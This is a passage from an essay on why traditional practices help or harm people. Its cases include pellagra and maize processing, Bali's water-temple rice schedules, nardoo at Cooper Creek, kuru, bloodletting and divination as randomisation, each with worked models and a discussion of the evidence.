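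Goldberger had shown by 1915 how to prevent pellagra through diet, but he did not know which substance in the diet was responsible. In 1937 Conrad Elvehjem and his colleagues identified the substance as niacin, which they extracted from liver and used to cure black tongue, a disease of dogs that resembles pellagra.

### What the mills took out

Southerners had eaten cornmeal without lime long before 1906, so the missing lime cannot by itself explain why the epidemic began then. They also had to lose their other sources of niacin. As farmers planted more of their land with cotton, they grew less food, and poor families came to live on salt pork, molasses and maize. Meanwhile, the Beall degerminator, patented in 1900 and 1901, removed the oily germ from the kernel. The resulting meal was finer and kept longer, but it had lost much of its niacin.

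Railways carried this meal from the Midwest to southern mill towns. In a survey of six such towns in South Carolina, almost 60% of residents ate imported cornmeal every day, and 80% never ate the local kind, which millers ground from the whole kernel between stones. Some southerners still ate hominy grits, so the old step of preparing maize in an alkaline solution had partly survived. Grits properly prepared this way contain more niacin than ordinary maize. But in 1935–36 southern households used only about an eighth of a pound of grits per person a week, compared with nearly a pound of cornmeal.

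Clay and colleagues used the boll weevil, a beetle that eats cotton, to test whether cotton had caused pellagra by displacing food crops. The beetle reached the Carolinas between 1917 and 1922, and farmers could do little to stop it. Many switched to maize, peanuts and sweet potatoes. Across 141 counties from 1915 to 1925, pellagra deaths fell 31% more after the beetle arrived in the counties that had grown the most cotton than in those that had grown less. The extra fall in the death rate, which allows for people moving away, was about 14%. Deaths from typhoid, tuberculosis, measles and pneumonia did not fall in the same way, so a general improvement in health is an unlikely explanation. The beetle also made farmers poorer, which would normally have made their diet worse.

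The study could not directly measure how much less niacin the imported meal contained than local food, and it did not test the effect of lime. It has good evidence that cotton displaced better food, but the degerminator's contribution is harder to estimate.

Once doctors knew about niacin, they could treat patients with it, and manufacturers could add it to food. Bakers began enriching bread in 1938, but many southerners baked their own. South Carolina required enrichment of bread and flour in 1942 and of cornmeal and grits in 1943, and North Carolina followed in 1945. Clay and colleagues estimate that, relative to other counties, the death rate in the counties with the most pellagra fell by about 16% after the discovery of niacin and about 11% after the enrichment laws. Rising wartime wages may account for some of this, since better-paid families could buy more milk and meat. By the 1950s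 pellagra had almost disappeared from the United States, and enriched grits protected families whether or not they knew anything about lime or niacin.

### How Balinese farmers share water and starve pests

Balinese farmers grow rice on flooded terraces below volcanic lakes. Since the eleventh century they have belonged to water-sharing associations called subaks, which meet to agree when to plant. Where several subaks draw on the same water, their representatives meet in a water temple. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) describes one such group on the Petanu river, made up of ten subaks covering 350 hectares, which chooses a cropping pattern once a year. The temple priests perform the rituals and leave the decisions to the farmers.

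The farmers have to balance two dangers:

- If they all plant at once, they all need water at once. Demand is greatest at the start, when the dry fields have to soak.
- If everybody plants at a different time, rats, insects and the diseases that insects carry can always move to a field where rice is growing. When neighbours harvest together and leave their land fallow together, the pests have nothing to eat and most of them die. Field measurements put the losses to pests at around 1% with coordinated fallows and upwards of 50% with continuous cropping.

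So neighbouring fields need the same schedule, while groups of fields further apart need different ones.

Pests also help explain why farmers near the top of a slope cooperate, when they could take the water first. Lansing and Miller model the problem with two farmers, one upstream of the other, each with a full harvest of 1. Suppose the downstream farmer loses 30% of his crop to water shortage if they plant at the same time, and both lose 40% to pests if they plant at different times. The upstream farmer then harvests 1 and the downstream farmer 0.7 if they plant at the same time, compared with 0.6 each if they don't. Both prefer to plant at the same time, and they need only a way to choose the date, which the temple provides.

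If pests took only 20%, the downstream farmer would harvest more by planting separately (0.8 against 0.7), but the two farmers' total harvest would fall from 1.7 to 1.6. The upstream farmer could persuade him to plant at the same time by giving up some water. If they split the shortage equally, each would harvest 0.85.

Farmers seem to see the problem in much the same way. In 1998 researchers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were worse. Farmers with fields at the lower end worried almost entirely about water, while those at the top worried about pests and water about equally. Recordings of meetings between subak leaders show that upstream leaders were more willing to synchronise when they feared pests.

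These answers came after the disasters of the Green Revolution, so they cannot show what farmers knew before then. But older evidence exists. Balinese has separate terms for planting whenever one likes and for planting on an agreed schedule. Mark Poffenberger and Mary Zurbuchen, who studied village farming in the 1970s, reported that people traditionally controlled insects by timing their planting, which kept the insects from breeding continuously. So many Balinese farmers knew what their practice was for, unlike most of the people in this report.

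### The order to plant continuously

In the 1970s Indonesia needed more rice for its growing population. On the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, the government brought in the high-yielding varieties, fertilisers and pesticides of the Green Revolution. It also required Balinese farmers to plant as often as they could, so the subaks and their temples no longer set the planting schedule. By 1977 farmers had planted the new rice on 70% of the terraces in southern Bali.

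Harvests rose at first, but within two years local officials were reporting "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations". Plant breeders responded with resistant varieties. One variety resisted the brown planthopper but caught tungro virus, and its replacement resisted tungro but succumbed to a fungus. Between 1982 and 1985 harvests fell sharply, and in some places pests destroyed almost the whole crop.

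Farmers asked to go back to the old schedule. *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, by Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo, reports that experts on the irrigation project took the request for religious conservatism or resistance to change, and that official reports had called the temple system a "rice cult". The anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing also tried to warn development officials, but they persisted with their plan. The planners did not know why the farmers planted as they did, but they could have found out by asking them.

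In 1985 the public works department in Tabanan, Bali's largest rice-growing district, blamed the pests on continuous and uncoordinated planting. By then farmers were returning to synchronised schedules on their own, and harvests began to recover. The Asian Development Bank acknowledged this in its final evaluation in 1992.

### What the models add, and what critics dispute

In 1993, Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer published a computer model of 172 subaks along two rivers. It calculated rainfall, river flow, rice growth and the spread of pests. After each simulated year, every subak compared its harvest with those of its four nearest neighbours and copied the schedule of the best one. Within ten simulated years, the subaks settled into a stable pattern close to the real temple schedules. The model's predicted harvests correlated at about 0.90 with real ones over two seasons in 1989.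 According to *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 newspaper report, Lansing and Kremer also compared seven ways of organising the region, from one schedule for everybody to 172 separate ones, and the temple system did best.

The subaks in the model use what earlier sections called success bias, and they need no idea of why a schedule works. Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces*, went further with a simpler model of 10,000 farms on a grid, each following one of four schedules. A farm's harvest is

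*H* = 5 − *a* / (0.1 + *f*ₚ) − *b* · *f*_w

where *f*ₚ is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule, *f*_w is the share of all farms on it, and *a* and *b* set how much damage pests and water shortages do. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 9.6, values that the researchers used, farms that choose at random harvest about 1.2 each, because only a quarter of their neighbours match them. If the four schedules instead form large blocks, a farm in the middle of a block harvests about 2.1. If all 10,000 farms follow one schedule, the formula gives a negative number, meaning that the crop fails for lack of water.

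When each farm copied its best neighbour, blocks formed within about ten harvests, or five years of double cropping. Copying the local majority also worked well, but copying a random neighbour did not. The researchers compared the simulated blocks with satellite images of six rice-growing regions and found a similar mix of sizes, with many small blocks and a few very large ones.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. As Lansing and colleagues say, such a mix of sizes can arise for many reasons, and the model matches the images only when pests and water stress are in a particular balance. The models show that copying could have produced the schedules, but not that it did, because farmers in real subaks discuss pests and water at length before they decide.

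Other critics doubt that fallowing together controls pests. The anthropologists Andrew Vayda and Falvo pointed to studies in Java in which it also reduced the wasps that eat planthoppers, or failed to stop leafhoppers from multiplying. Lansing replied that the leafhopper study used plots only ten metres square, far too small to starve a flying insect, and that his own surveys in Bali in the 1990s found fewer pests where subaks fallowed together. The size of the area does seem to matter. In Java, synchronised planting worked over 10 to 100 hectares, but not over thousands of hectares with long fallows, apparently because the pests' natural enemies recovered too slowly. Researchers who re-analysed the 1993 model also found that its results depended on how pests behave and how farmers make choices.

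The Green Revolution changed the rice, the chemicals and the planting schedule at almost the same time, so the crop failures of the 1980s cannot show which change did the most harm. Pesticides also kill the insects that eat pests, and the new varieties were more vulnerable to some diseases. The recovery is better evidence for the schedule, because farmers went back to planting together while still growing much of the new rice. Neither the failures nor the recovery was a controlled trial, but together with the field measurements they make a good case that coordinated planting protects the crop.

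### Burke, Wills and nardoo

In 1861 Burke, Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek on their way back from crossing Australia. The Yandruwandha people gave them food, including cakes of nardoo, a small fern whose hard spore cases they ground into flour. When the Yandruwandha moved on, the three men gathered and ground nardoo themselves, and it became their main food. It filled them up, but they grew weaker. Wills wrote in his diary that "starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant", apart from the weakness and his inability to move. He and Burke died. King found the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived in September.

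Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys thiamine (vitamin B1). According to the Australian Native Plants Society, Aboriginal people mixed the flour with plenty of water into a thin paste, which they ate raw or cooked as thin cakes. The water washed out or diluted the enzyme. The explorers copied the gathering and grinding but not this step. They might have learned it if Burke had not antagonised the people who knew it. He disliked depending on people he considered inferior and rudely refused their gifts of food, according to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*.

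For many years people assumed that nardoo simply had too little food value. In the 1990s, nutrition researchers found a pattern in the explorers' journals that fitted beriberi, the disease caused by a lack of thiamine. King's lasting nerve damage in both legs also fits. The Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* calls beriberi the probable cause of death, while the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* says the men died of malnutrition, hastened by beriberi. The second account seems safer, because the men were exhausted and short of every kind of food, and nobody can tell from a diary how much beriberi alone contributed.

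Washing the flour might not have saved the explorers, because washing removes only part of the enzyme's effect and the Yandruwandha also ate many other foods that supplied thiamine. The explorers could have prepared every cake correctly and still fallen ill from eating little else, just as Tukanoans who gave up fish might fall ill on well-processed cassava.

### How long people took to find the cause

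| Case | Who lacked the knowledge | How soon the harm appeared | How long before anyone explained it | What ended the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maize in Europe and the American South | Growers, millers and doctors | About six months on a poor diet | About 200 years from Casal's description to niacin, or 31 from the start of the American epidemic | Better diets, then niacin in flour and cornmeal |
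| Rice in Bali | Planners, but not many of the farmers | Within about two years | Farmers soon blamed the new schedule, and officials took about ten years to agree | Farmers planted together again |
| Nardoo at Cooper Creek | The explorers | Weeks | About 130 years | King lived with people who knew how to eat well there |

Pellagra develops faster than the Balinese harvests collapsed, yet people took far longer to explain it. The speed of the harm evidently mattered less than whether people could see what had changed. Balinese farmers could compare their harvests with what the same fields had produced before the new rules. The damage in Bali, like the konzo epidemic of 1981, also followed an abrupt change, so people knew where to look. European peasants had never cooked maize with lime, so they could not remember a time when they had eaten the same food and been healthier.

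Ignorance did not always cause the delay. The Balinese farmers had an explanation years before the officials accepted it, and Goldberger could prevent pellagra 22 years before Elvehjem identified the vitamin. Those delays lasted so long partly because the people who suffered were poor and had little say over farm policy or what the company store sold.

Bali could restore its practice because farmers who had planted under the temples were still alive and the temples had kept up their ceremonies. If the order had stood for two generations, few farmers would have remembered how to negotiate a schedule. Enriching flour and cornmeal depends instead on mills and lawmakers keeping it up. In a 1957 survey, mills enriched most cornmeal, but less often in Florida and Virginia. The law did not require it in those states, and shoppers could not have tasted the difference.

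## Harmful traditions and why they persist

Many peoples have kept customs that hurt them, sometimes for centuries. The theory that selection builds good practices has trouble explaining this, because selection should also remove bad ones. De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling point out in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (2014) that medicine is the worst anomaly, since what people learn from their culture is fairly reliable in most other parts of life.

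Selection removes a practice only if its followers do visibly worse than non-followers and learners then copy the non-followers, but either condition can fail.

### Kuru

The Fore of the Eastern Highlands of Papua New Guinea used to eat their dead relatives out of respect. *Kuru, the First Human Prion Disease* describes how the dead person's maternal kin cut up the body and ate nearly all of it, including the brain. This spread kuru, a fatal brain disease caused by a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the protein misfold too.

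According to *An overview of human prion diseases*, kuru killed 1–2% of the population at its peak (presumably each year) and left some villages without adult women. Boys stopped taking much part in the feasts at six to eight, and men who did eat mostly ate muscle, which is less infectious than brain. *A clinical study of kuru patients with long incubation periods* reports that adult men made up only 2% of cases.

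The Fore blamed sorcerers for the disease and had little reason to suspect the funerals. The known gaps between infection and illness range from about five years to over 50. A woman who fell ill had usually been to many funerals, but so had healthy women around her. *Kuru* notes that many nearby groups had the same rites and never developed the disease, so comparing themselves with their neighbours would have misled the Fore further.

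Doctors began studying kuru in 1957. It ran in families, so some suspected a gene. In the early 1960s the anthropologists Robert and Shirley Glasse asked older people about the past and learned that the disease was only a few decades old, too recent for a deadly gene to have become so common. They also found that who ate what at the feasts matched who fell ill. Then Carleton Gajdusek and his colleagues injected brain tissue from victims into the brains of chimpanzees, which developed a similar disease after about a year and a half. The best evidence came later, when most children born after 1956, and all those born after 1959, escaped kuru even if their mothers had it.

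By then the custom was disappearing because the Australian authorities had banned it in the mid-1950s, before anyone knew that it spread kuru. The South Fore went on eating their dead in secret for the rest of the decade. Natural selection did act on the Fore through kuru, but it favoured versions of the prion gene that resist the disease. The epidemic had run for about 30 years before the ban, and the deaths had not led the Fore to give up the custom.

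### Throwing away the first milk

For a few days after giving birth, a mother produces colostrum, a thick, yellowish milk full of antibodies. In parts of South Asia and Africa, mothers have traditionally thrown it away as dirty or stale and given the baby honey, water or animal milk instead. Karen Edmond and her colleagues followed nearly 11,000 newborns in rural Ghana and reported in 2006 that those who began breastfeeding after the first day were more than twice as likely to die in their first month as those who began earlier. Part of the difference could be because weak babies may start late, although the researchers counted only babies who survived to the second day, which should reduce this effect.

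Suppose that throwing away colostrum raises a baby's risk of dying in its first month from 2% to 4%. In a village with 50 births a year, that means an average of two deaths a year instead of one. Even a midwife who attended every birth would struggle to notice, because the number of deaths varies that much from year to year by chance. If every mother throws the colostrum away, the midwife also has no babies who received it to compare with.

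The persistence of withholding colostrum from newborns is a problem for the explanation of the Fijian fish taboos during pregnancy and breastfeeding. The taboos prevent a harm that is no more common than the harm from withholding colostrum, and usually less serious. If copying could lead women to adopt a rule with so small a benefit, it should also have led them to abandon a custom that kills babies. Selection may be too weak to do either reliably, or people's disgust at the look of colostrum may be strong enough to outweigh it.

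### Only the successes speak up

If people who got better after using a remedy are more likely to talk about it than those who didn't, the remedy will sound better than it is. To measure this effect, de Barra and colleagues compared clinical trials of the Atkins diet with 1,359 Amazon reviews of the diet's book, 587 of which gave both a weight change and a time. After six months, reviewers reported losing about 25 kg on average, while people in the trials had lost about 7 kg. In the most detailed comparison, 93% of reviewers and 27% of trial participants had lost at least 10 kg.

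The researchers found a similar gap for herbal and vitamin pills that women take to help them conceive. Among reviewers who had taken the pills for about one menstrual cycle, 100 of 190 (53%) said they were pregnant. In a German study of women trying to conceive, 129 of 340 (38%) became pregnant in the first cycle. The German women had no known fertility problems and had learned how to time intercourse, while the reviewers who gave their history had typically been trying for a year.

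The exaggeration in the diet book's reviews was about the same throughout 1996 to 2012, whereas fake reviews would probably have clustered around new editions. Some of the gap between the reviews and the trial results must come from people who gave up after a fortnight and so never reviewed their sixth month. Knowing this doesn't help a reader who is choosing a diet. In an experiment with 100 people, most preferred a diet with ordinary Amazon reviews to one whose reviews the researchers had selected and edited to match the trial results. The star ratings swayed them, but a larger reported weight loss made no difference on its own.

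If this bias flattered every remedy equally, people would still choose the best one. De Barra and colleagues prove that it need not. Let *d*(*x*) be the distribution of outcomes among patients and *f*(*x*) the chance that a patient with outcome *x* tells anyone, which rises as outcomes improve. The average outcome a learner hears about is then

∫ *x* *d*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫ *d*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*

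For any remedy, there is a strictly worse one that sounds better under some bias of this kind. Here is an invented example with 100 patients for each remedy, where a full recovery scores 10, a partial recovery 5 and getting worse 0:

| | Recover fully (80% tell others) | Recover partly (40% tell others) | Get worse (10% tell others) | True average | Average people hear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
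| Remedy A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Remedy B | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Remedy A keeps 50 people from getting worse, but they only get half better, and the ones who talk about it hurt its reputation. Most of the people Remedy B fails don't talk about it.

The bias depends on some patients going unnoticed. Amazon customers can easily go unnoticed, but people in a Fijian village of 150 would know who was ill. Even there, though, patients who die can't report their results. De Barra and colleagues point out that if a treatment kills the weakest patients, the survivors a doctor meets later will look healthier than patients he never treated.

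### Remedies on display for longer

Ineffective remedies can also spread without any bias in what people say. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, note that people mostly use a remedy while they are ill. A patient whose remedy doesn't work stays ill and keeps using it for longer, so more people see the remedy and copy it.

In the simplest version of their model, each patient falls ill once and shows the remedy only while ill. The average number of people who take it up from one patient is

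*c* / (*r* + *e* + *g* + *m*)

where *c* is how many people a sick user converts per year, *r* is the rate at which people recover anyway, *e* is the extra recovery the remedy brings, *g* is the rate at which users give it up, and *m* is the death rate. The remedy spreads if the result is above one. A good remedy has a large *e*, which shortens the display, but also a small *g*, because satisfied users keep to it.

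Tanaka and colleagues set *c* at 12 and assumed that an untreated illness lasts two months on average, so *r* is 6. If users give up a useless remedy at a rate of 4 a year, then, ignoring deaths, each converts 12 / (6 + 4) = 1.2 people, and the remedy spreads. If a remedy triples the speed of recovery (*e* = 12) and users give it up at a rate of only 1 a year, each converts 12 / (6 + 12 + 1) = 0.63 people, and it dies out. The order reverses if users are less patient. With *g* at 20 for the useless remedy and 3 for the good one, each user converts 0.46 people to the useless remedy and 0.57 to the good one. Useless remedies therefore do best where people persist with them, for example because custom demands it or because the remedy was hard to learn.

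Effective remedies also do better in the model if people keep using them after they recover or if the illness recurs, because cured patients then have more chances to show the cure to others. Tanaka and colleagues use this to explain why people argue less about traditional food techniques than about traditional medicine. Hunger returns every day and nobody recovers from it without eating, so a bad way of finding food should not last. This explanation is reasonable for hunger but doesn't extend to food safety, since badly processed cassava fills the stomach as well as safe cassava does.

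The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on the assumption that people copy remedies in proportion to how often they see them, without judging whether they work. Tanaka and colleagues support this assumption with studies of pottery designs, baby names and dog breeds, which people don't choose for their health. They do have a good reason to think medicine is hard to judge, since a neighbour who recovered may have had a different illness or might have recovered anyway. Their examples include eating a vulture to treat syphilis and burning the legs of lame horses, which owners have done for millennia although trials have found it ineffective. The model can explain these examples, but so can other theories.

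### Bloodletting

For more than 2,000 years, European doctors bled patients to treat almost everything. In 1824 a French sergeant fainted from blood loss after being stabbed in the chest. Over the next few weeks his doctors drew about 4.8 litres more, not counting the blood taken by leeches. He survived, and his physician wrote that the bleeding had saved his life.

Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015) searched a large database of ethnographies and found that many unrelated peoples let blood, for different illnesses and by different methods. European doctors inherited bloodletting from respected Greek authorities, but Greek prestige cannot explain this wider pattern, and neither can a real medical benefit. *Universal Cognitive Mechanisms Explain the Cultural Success of Bloodletting* attributes the practice's success to its appeal to the human mind. Most of the peoples in the detailed accounts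 thought they were removing bad blood, and most at least sometimes cut near the part that hurt.

The researchers then had Americans pass stories down a chain, each person retelling what the last had written. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common treatments, and the details that lasted best were also the most common around the world. In a third experiment, a story about an accidental cut turned into a story about bloodletting. The experiments have limits, since the participants had probably heard of bloodletting in history lessons, and remembering a story about it is easier than agreeing to be bled. But the worldwide pattern does not depend on the experiments, and together they make a good case that the idea of letting something bad out of the body comes easily to people. In the summary of a talk, Miton describes vaccination as the opposite case, an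 effective practice that goes against people's intuitions and meets hostility.

Doctors could also explain away their failures. *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, an 1836 review, criticized English doctors for thinking that a large enough bleeding could stop an inflammation at once. If the first bleeding did not work, they concluded that they had taken too little blood and bled the patient again, sometimes four times or more. The reviewer blamed this "insular rashness" for killing patients, and French timidity for letting them die.

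He was reviewing the work of Pierre Louis, a Paris physician who wanted doctors to count their cases and stop using phrases such as "more or less". Of 41 pneumonia patients whom doctors bled early in the illness, 18 died (44%), compared with 9 of the 36 they bled later (25%). Every patient was bled, so the figures cannot show what would have happened without bleeding. Doctors may also have bled the sickest patients first, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 12. Still, the figures do not support the belief that early bleeding saved lives. As a later American discussion in *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association* pointed out, otherwise healthy people usually survive pneumonia under any treatment or none, so the French sergeant's recovery after bleeding is no evidence that it helped.

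Such evidence may not be why doctors gave up bloodletting. According to *The Open Body Closed*, Swedish doctors gave it up without openly weighing its merits. From the late 1860s they increasingly described it as something that quacks and peasants did. A leading medical textbook still recommended it for some purposes in 1923.

### Getting better at seeming to work

*Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture* (Singh, 2022) argues more generally that people keep and pass on practices that seem to them to meet their goals, which Singh calls subjective selection. Over time, this makes the practices seem more and more effective. The process produces practices that work when people can see the results, as with full jars of beans, but it may produce ones that only look as if they work when people can't.

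Suppose two healers treat fevers that mostly pass within a week. One advises rest, while the other goes into a trance, speaks in a strange voice and seems to pull something bloody out of the patient. Their patients recover equally often, but more of them will probably return to the second healer, and her apprentices will learn the performance and add to it. After several generations it may be an intricate skill that no individual could have invented, like building a kayak, but no better at curing fever than rest. This would explain why shamanism is so common. Singh (2025), in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*, argues that societies repeatedly develop strikingly similar traditions of this kind. The same process may have produced some of the elaborate procedures used in divination.

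A tradition's intricacy is therefore weak evidence that it works, although Henrich's admirers often treat it as strong evidence. Singh's theory also has a weakness, because once a practice has survived, it is easy to say that it must have seemed useful to somebody. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure how effective people think a practice is before finding out whether it spread.

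### Rules that outlast their conditions

A good practice can also turn bad after people adopt it. Suppose 99% of households in the bean valley use ash when a new mould arrives that grows well in ash. Now 60% of the ash households have a full jar in spring, compared with 90% of those who store their beans plain. Young couples still copy households with full jars, but almost all of those households use ash. The ratio of plain to ash households grows by half in each generation, so plain storage takes 12 generations, or about 300 years, to become the majority practice.

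The Fore funerals may belong here. One hypothesis is that the epidemic began when mourners ate someone who had developed Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a rare prion disease that can arise without infection. The custom may have been harmless before that death, as it apparently remained for the neighbouring groups.

HIV may have made another custom more harmful. Many people in sub-Saharan Africa blame mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, on sorcery and treat it with traditional remedies. Before HIV, an ineffective remedy meant some extra days of pain for the mother. But mastitis raises the amount of virus in an infected woman's milk, so failing to cure it may now contribute to infecting her baby. Tanaka and colleagues report this as a concern and do not estimate how many infections it has caused.

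### Customs that suit the people who enforce them

The people who decide whether to keep a custom are sometimes not the ones it harms. Meyer-Rochow describes the Onabasulu of Papua New Guinea, who thought menstruation made women permanently sickly and forbade them fresh meat, while young unmarried men got the best food and had the fewest taboos. Among the Orang Asli of Malaysia, men readily remind younger women and children of the dangers of eating unfamiliar animals. A rule like this may leave women short of protein, but a boy who copies successful men sees nothing wrong with it. Meyer-Rochow's informants in Papua New Guinea were all men, so he may have missed what women thought of the taboos or how often they broke them.

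### How many traditions help?

The anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected cases like these in *Sick Societies* (1992). He objected to his colleagues' common assumption that a custom must do some good if a people has kept it for a long time. He argued that every society, including small traditional ones, has some beliefs and practices that harm its members. One of his examples was the Tasmanians, whose supposed technological decline is now disputed. The book documents many harmful customs, but Edgerton chose them because they were harmful, just as Henrich chose cassava because its processing works, so we can't use either set of examples to estimate how common harmful or useful traditions are.

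An invented example shows how far famous cases can mislead. Suppose people start 1,000 new practices, of which 100 help, 600 do nothing and 300 do harm. Later generations keep 80% of the helpful ones, half of the useless ones and 20% of the harmful ones. Selection has worked quite well, but only 80 of the 440 surviving practices (18%) help anyone. If researchers publish studies of half the surviving helpful practices and one in 20 of the other survivors, they will describe 40 successes and 18 other cases. A reader who took these cases as typical would conclude that about 69% of traditions are useful.

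Researchers also miss the most destructive traditions. The first European to see kuru was a gold prospector, in 1936. If the disease had emptied the Fore villages a century earlier, nobody would have recorded their funerals or what killed them. Survivors of such disasters usually join another people and adopt its customs, leaving even less evidence for anthropologists.

In *Not By Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd (2005) illustrate the processes of cultural evolution mostly with examples in which one process is arguably dominant. They acknowledge that hardly anyone knows how much each process contributes in real cases.

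Nobody seems to have drawn a random sample of traditions and checked how many help. Maggiulli and colleagues' collection of pregnancy taboos comes close, but it covers people's reasons for the taboos and not what the taboos do. For many remedies, the data do not exist. *Are we romanticizing traditional knowledge?* reports that indigenous people who work with researchers often want to know whether their medicines work, and that researchers often cannot tell them.

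A few partial counts exist:

- **Medicines in Malaysia.** Tanaka and colleagues cite nearly 25,000 applications to register traditional medicines, of which the authorities rejected 37.3% as unsafe or ineffective. This is not an estimate for traditions in general, because companies choose which products to submit, and a product can pass without good evidence that it cures anything.
- **Bloodletting.** Ethnographers recorded it in 15 of 60 societies in a sample that takes one society from each of 60 cultural areas. The true share is probably higher, since an ethnographer may not have noticed or mentioned it. So at least a quarter of these societies had one particular treatment that seldom helps, though a small cut on the forehead does far less damage than the sergeant's doctors did.
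- **Tsimane knowledge.** *The relevance of traditional knowledge systems for ethnopharmacological research* reports that Tsimane adults in Bolivia who share more of their group's traditional knowledge are better nourished and have healthier children. This tests the whole body of knowledge and not a famous part of it, which is an advantage. But healthy people may find it easier to learn, and a body of knowledge can be good for people overall while containing harmful customs.

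The Tsimane result is probably the best evidence that inherited know-how helps people on balance. But it is weak evidence about any single practice, and a newcomer usually has to decide about one practice at a time. Anyone doing a proper survey would also have to decide what counts as one practice, since the Tukanoan method for cassava could be one tradition or five. They would have to allow for circumstances too, because the same funeral rite was deadly among the Fore and apparently harmless a few valleys away.

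## Divination: following answers that cannot be checked

Unlike the traditions described so far, which give everybody the same rule, such as letting the dough stand or leaving barracuda alone, divination gives a new answer to each question. People use it to learn hidden things, such as where the game is or who caused an illness, by reading signs in burnt bones, bird calls or the death of a chicken. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, think that most societies, perhaps all, have had some form of it. Long before AI oracles existed, then, people were acting on answers whose source they could not question.

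According to one well-known argument, hunters looking for caribou can sometimes do best by following signs read from a bone, even though the signs contain no information about where the caribou are.

### Caribou and cracked bones

*Divination: A New Perspective* (Omar Khayyam Moore, 1957) discusses the Naskapi, caribou hunters in Labrador. When they did not know where to hunt, they held an animal's shoulder blade over hot coals and read the cracks and burnt spots as a map, a practice called scapulimancy.

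Moore argued that hunters who choose for themselves fall into habits, such as returning to the site of their last kill. The animals then learn to avoid those places, or the hunters kill too many there. The cracks in a bone don't depend on past hunts, so hunters who follow them have no habits for the caribou to learn. Henrich retells the argument using game theory, which studies situations where each side's best choice depends on what the other side does.

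Here is an invented version with two valleys. The narrow valley is the better place to hunt, because caribou have trouble escaping from it. The table gives the hunters' chance of a kill:

| | Herd in the narrow valley | Herd in the open valley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunters go to the narrow valley | 90% | 0% |
| Hunters go to the open valley | 0% | 60% |

Hunters who always go to the narrow valley will kill nothing once the herd learns to avoid it. Suppose instead that they go there with probability *h*. Their chance of a kill is 0.9*h* if the herd is in the narrow valley and 0.6(1 − *h*) if it is in the open one. A herd that has learned their habits will stay wherever the chance is lower, so the hunters do best by making the two chances equal. This gives *h* = 0.4, so they should visit the narrow valley less than half the time even though it is the better place to hunt. Their chance of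 a kill is then 36% wherever the herd goes.

Hunters must also choose unpredictably, which is hard for someone who has just made a kill and wants to go back to the same place. Consulting a bone makes this easier, though the Naskapi need not have thought of it as a way to choose at random. *The Cultural Evolution of Games of Chance* argues that people usually need considerable help from their culture to see uncertain outcomes as random.

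The benefit of following the bone depends on how the bones crack and how the caribou behave. If the cracks point to each valley half the time, a herd that moves to the open valley cuts the hunters' chance of success to 30%. If the caribou follow their food and spend 70% of their time in the narrow valley, hunters who always go there succeed 63% of the time, while those who follow the bone still succeed 36% of the time.

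### Whether the Naskapi really hunted at random

By the early 1980s, introductory anthropology textbooks were discussing Moore's idea. Vollweiler and Sanchez (1983), in *Divination*, object that Naskapi hunters do not choose hunting places at random, because they steer the divination towards places they already prefer. They add that people turn to scapulimancy in ecological crises, and that the number of caribou does not vary with the number that people kill.

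The first objection is the most serious, because a hunter who sees his favourite valley in the cracks is still following his habits. The objection about caribou numbers undermines the idea that the bone prevents overhunting, but caribou could still learn to avoid particular places. The point about crises could even help Moore. Hungry hunters who have already tried their usual places may gain from going somewhere they would not have chosen, though any new place might do. Settling the matter would require records of where the bones pointed, where the hunters went and what they killed, and nobody seems to have made them.

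Moore's theory also leaves much of the practice unexplained. According to the catalogue entry for the Field Museum's *shoulder blade*, the Montagnais of Lake St John, close relatives of the Naskapi, consulted oracles about the weather, illness and personal matters as well as where to hunt. A random answer does not help anyone predict the weather.

### Birds and rice in Borneo

The anthropologist Michael Dove made a similar argument about the Kantu' of Borneo, who clear patches of forest to grow rice. Before clearing a patch, a household listens for certain birds. Whether the omen is good or bad can depend on the kind of bird and the direction of its call, and after a bad one the household looks for another site. Dove found that the omens had no connection with how well rice would grow there, and he thought this made them useful. Rain and floods vary so much that last year's harvest is a poor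 guide to this year's. Farmers who follow birds are less tempted to put all their fields on the kind of land that did well last time, so the village's fields end up on different kinds of land.

Suppose a village has 20 households with one field each. Fields by the river fail in wet years, hillside fields fail in dry ones, and any field that survives yields ten sacks. Nobody can forecast the weather, and wet and dry years are equally common, so a household averages five sacks a year wherever it plants. But if everyone copies last year's most successful farmers, all 20 fields will be on the same kind of land, and about every other year the whole village will harvest nothing. If bird omens scatter the fields across both kinds of land, about half the households will have a harvest in any year and can feed the rest.

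Success bias, which spread the use of ash in the bean valley, does harm here because last year's success was luck. It also couldn't easily spread the use of omens, because in this example a household that follows the birds harvests no more on average than its neighbours, so nobody has a reason to copy it. For the practice to spread, it would need another advantage, such as spreading a household's fields over different places, or villages that used omens would have to outlast those that did not.

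Dove's argument needs fewer assumptions than Moore's because it does not depend on animals learning to avoid hunters. But both arguments are weaker if people can still choose for themselves, as a farmer does when he keeps returning to a favourite site until he hears a good omen.

### The Azande chicken test

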